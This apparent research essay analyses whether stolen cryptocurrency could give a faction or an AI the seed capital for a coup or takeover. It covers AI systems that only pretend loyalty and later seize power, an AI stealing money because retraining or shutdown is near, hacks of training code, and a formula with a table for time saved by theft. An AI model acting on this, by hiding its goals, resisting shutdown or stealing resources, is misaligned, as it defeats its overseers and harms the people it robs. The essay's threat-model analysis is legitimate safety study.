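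A faction inside a government might also want money that the legislature doesn't control, and stolen cryptocurrency could provide it. In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the profits to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to fund. They needed only a few million dollars. However, the deals became public within about a year and a half, and several officials were convicted.

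To make coups harder, Forethought recommends using strong AI to secure governments, militaries and AI companies before anyone releases it widely. It also wants several people to review any use of the AI for hacking. It admits simply banning this use wouldn't work well, because defenders have to look for flaws the same way attackers do.

### Starting with nothing

Writers who expect an AI to get its first resources for a takeover by hacking usually imagine one with no office, company or legal identity. *AI could defeat all of us combined* summarises Bostrom's version, in which a superintelligence quickly generates vast wealth for itself or its human allies. A common argument for this is that criminals already steal hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a superintelligence surely could too.

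An AI could surely steal the money. But criminals who steal hundreds of millions haven't become powerful, except for those who already worked for a state. To become powerful, the AI would need to use the money in a way those criminals couldn't. It might invent new technology, as in Bostrom's story, or run thousands of copies of itself. In both cases, its other abilities would matter more than the theft.

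This view conflicts with Forethought's less than it seems to, because they address different questions. Forethought asks who could seize a country if strong AI did what its controllers wanted, and people who already have the data centres are the obvious candidates. The other writers ask how an AI with nothing could get started, and theft is an obvious way. The two sides would disagree about whether such an AI could catch up with companies that had similar models and hundreds of times its computing power. Catching up would be very difficult unless those companies' own systems helped it.

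An AI inside a leading company may do better to wait and gain resources through its position than to steal them. Forethought notes that a leader might unknowingly stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that those systems could later take power for themselves. The leader would have given them their data centres and weapons. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly describes a company whose internal AI systems gather enough wealth and resources to take over other centres of power. Theft makes more sense for an AI that can't wait, for example because its developer is about to retrain it or shut it down.

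#### An outside group

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that models like Claude Mythos Preview reduce the number of people needed to disrupt important systems at a decisive moment, whether those people are inside or outside an AI company. It also predicts that similar abilities will reach other companies and eventually freely downloadable models. AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models supports this prediction.

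Disruption helps most when somebody is ready to take advantage of it. A power cut during a disputed election might be very useful to a faction that already had troops, but a group without them would achieve little beyond the power cut itself.

Outsiders might do better to steal control of the AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong presenting the Forethought report, feared hackers as much as leaders. The commenter argued that however few people a company trusts, many more outsiders may be able to break in. A hacker could impersonate one of the trusted few, or secretly alter the code that trains the model. This is a good objection to any ranking based only on who holds office, because a successful hack would give an outsider the insiders' main advantage without any laundering. But the company would probably defend itself with the strongest AI available,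 and any change to the training code would have to survive every later inspection.

### Stolen seed capital

The argument for theft as a shortcut is strongest when the theft is small and happens only once. A controller could steal a few million dollars, rent some machines, and then earn money honestly by selling the AI's work. A single small theft avoids most of the price falls, attention and linked clues that larger or repeated thefts bring.

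The benefit can be measured as time saved. Let *K* be what the controller already has, *D* the time in which it doubles through honest work, *U* the usable take and *L* the delay before the stolen money is ready to spend. During that delay, the controller's own money grows as well, to *K* × 2^(*L*/*D*). The theft then puts the controller ahead by

time saved = *D* × log₂(1 + *U* ÷ (*K* × 2^(*L*/*D*))).

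Suppose that honest work doubles the money every four months, the rate used earlier for illustration.

| Already has | Usable take | Time saved if the money is ready at once | Time saved if it takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5 million | 23 months | 17 months |
| $1 million | $5 million | 10 months | 6 months |
| $50 billion | $1.21 billion | 4 days | less than 2 days |

A controller with $100,000 would gain well over a year from theft, even after a long delay. If several groups had equally strong AI, that head start could decide which of them grew large. Someone with $50 billion would gain almost nothing from a far bigger theft.

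The calculation assumes that lack of money limits the controller's growth, which may not be true. At $2.74 an hour per GPU, a copy that needs eight GPUs costs about $22 an hour to run. If it earned $50 an hour, the remaining $28 would cover the rent on a second set of GPUs. The controller could then grow as fast as customers and machines became available, and $5 million would help only if customers paid late or sellers wanted a large deposit.

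#### Honest seed money

Someone with a strong AI can also raise money lawfully, sometimes very quickly. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it was about three months old and had around ten employees and no product. Few people have Sutskever's reputation, but a controller who could show investors a working strong AI would hardly need it.

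People who can find software flaws can earn money lawfully by reporting them. In 2022, the bridge operator Wormhole paid a researcher $10 million for reporting a flaw in its software. Such payments are rare and usually much smaller than what a thief could have taken, but the researcher could spend the money immediately and put the achievement on a CV.

Theft makes the most sense for those who can't use these routes. A group running a stolen model can't show it to investors. A sanctioned state can't sign a contract in its own name, and an AI acting alone can't sign one at all. They will have the same problem earning money honestly, because customers and banks also want to know whom they are dealing with. A front company with a human director might solve it, but they would then depend on the director.

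North Korea has used stolen or invented identities to place thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies. In 2024, UN experts reported estimates that these workers brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year. North Korea's crypto thefts averaged $600 million a year before 2026, without subtracting laundering losses. If a heavily sanctioned state can earn nearly as much from disguised work as from theft, an AI that is good at remote work might not need to steal its seed capital.

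#### Keeping the business

A business founded on stolen money can grow to be worth more than the amount stolen, but the thief can still lose the gains through legal action. Before it collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX group had invested $500 million in Anthropic, then a young company. In 2024, the managers of the FTX bankruptcy sold that stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors, and Bankman-Fried got nothing from the sale.

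A controller who invested stolen money in a business would face the same risk for years, with more to lose as the business grew. They could try to repay the victim once they were rich, but an anonymous repayment might give investigators a new lead.
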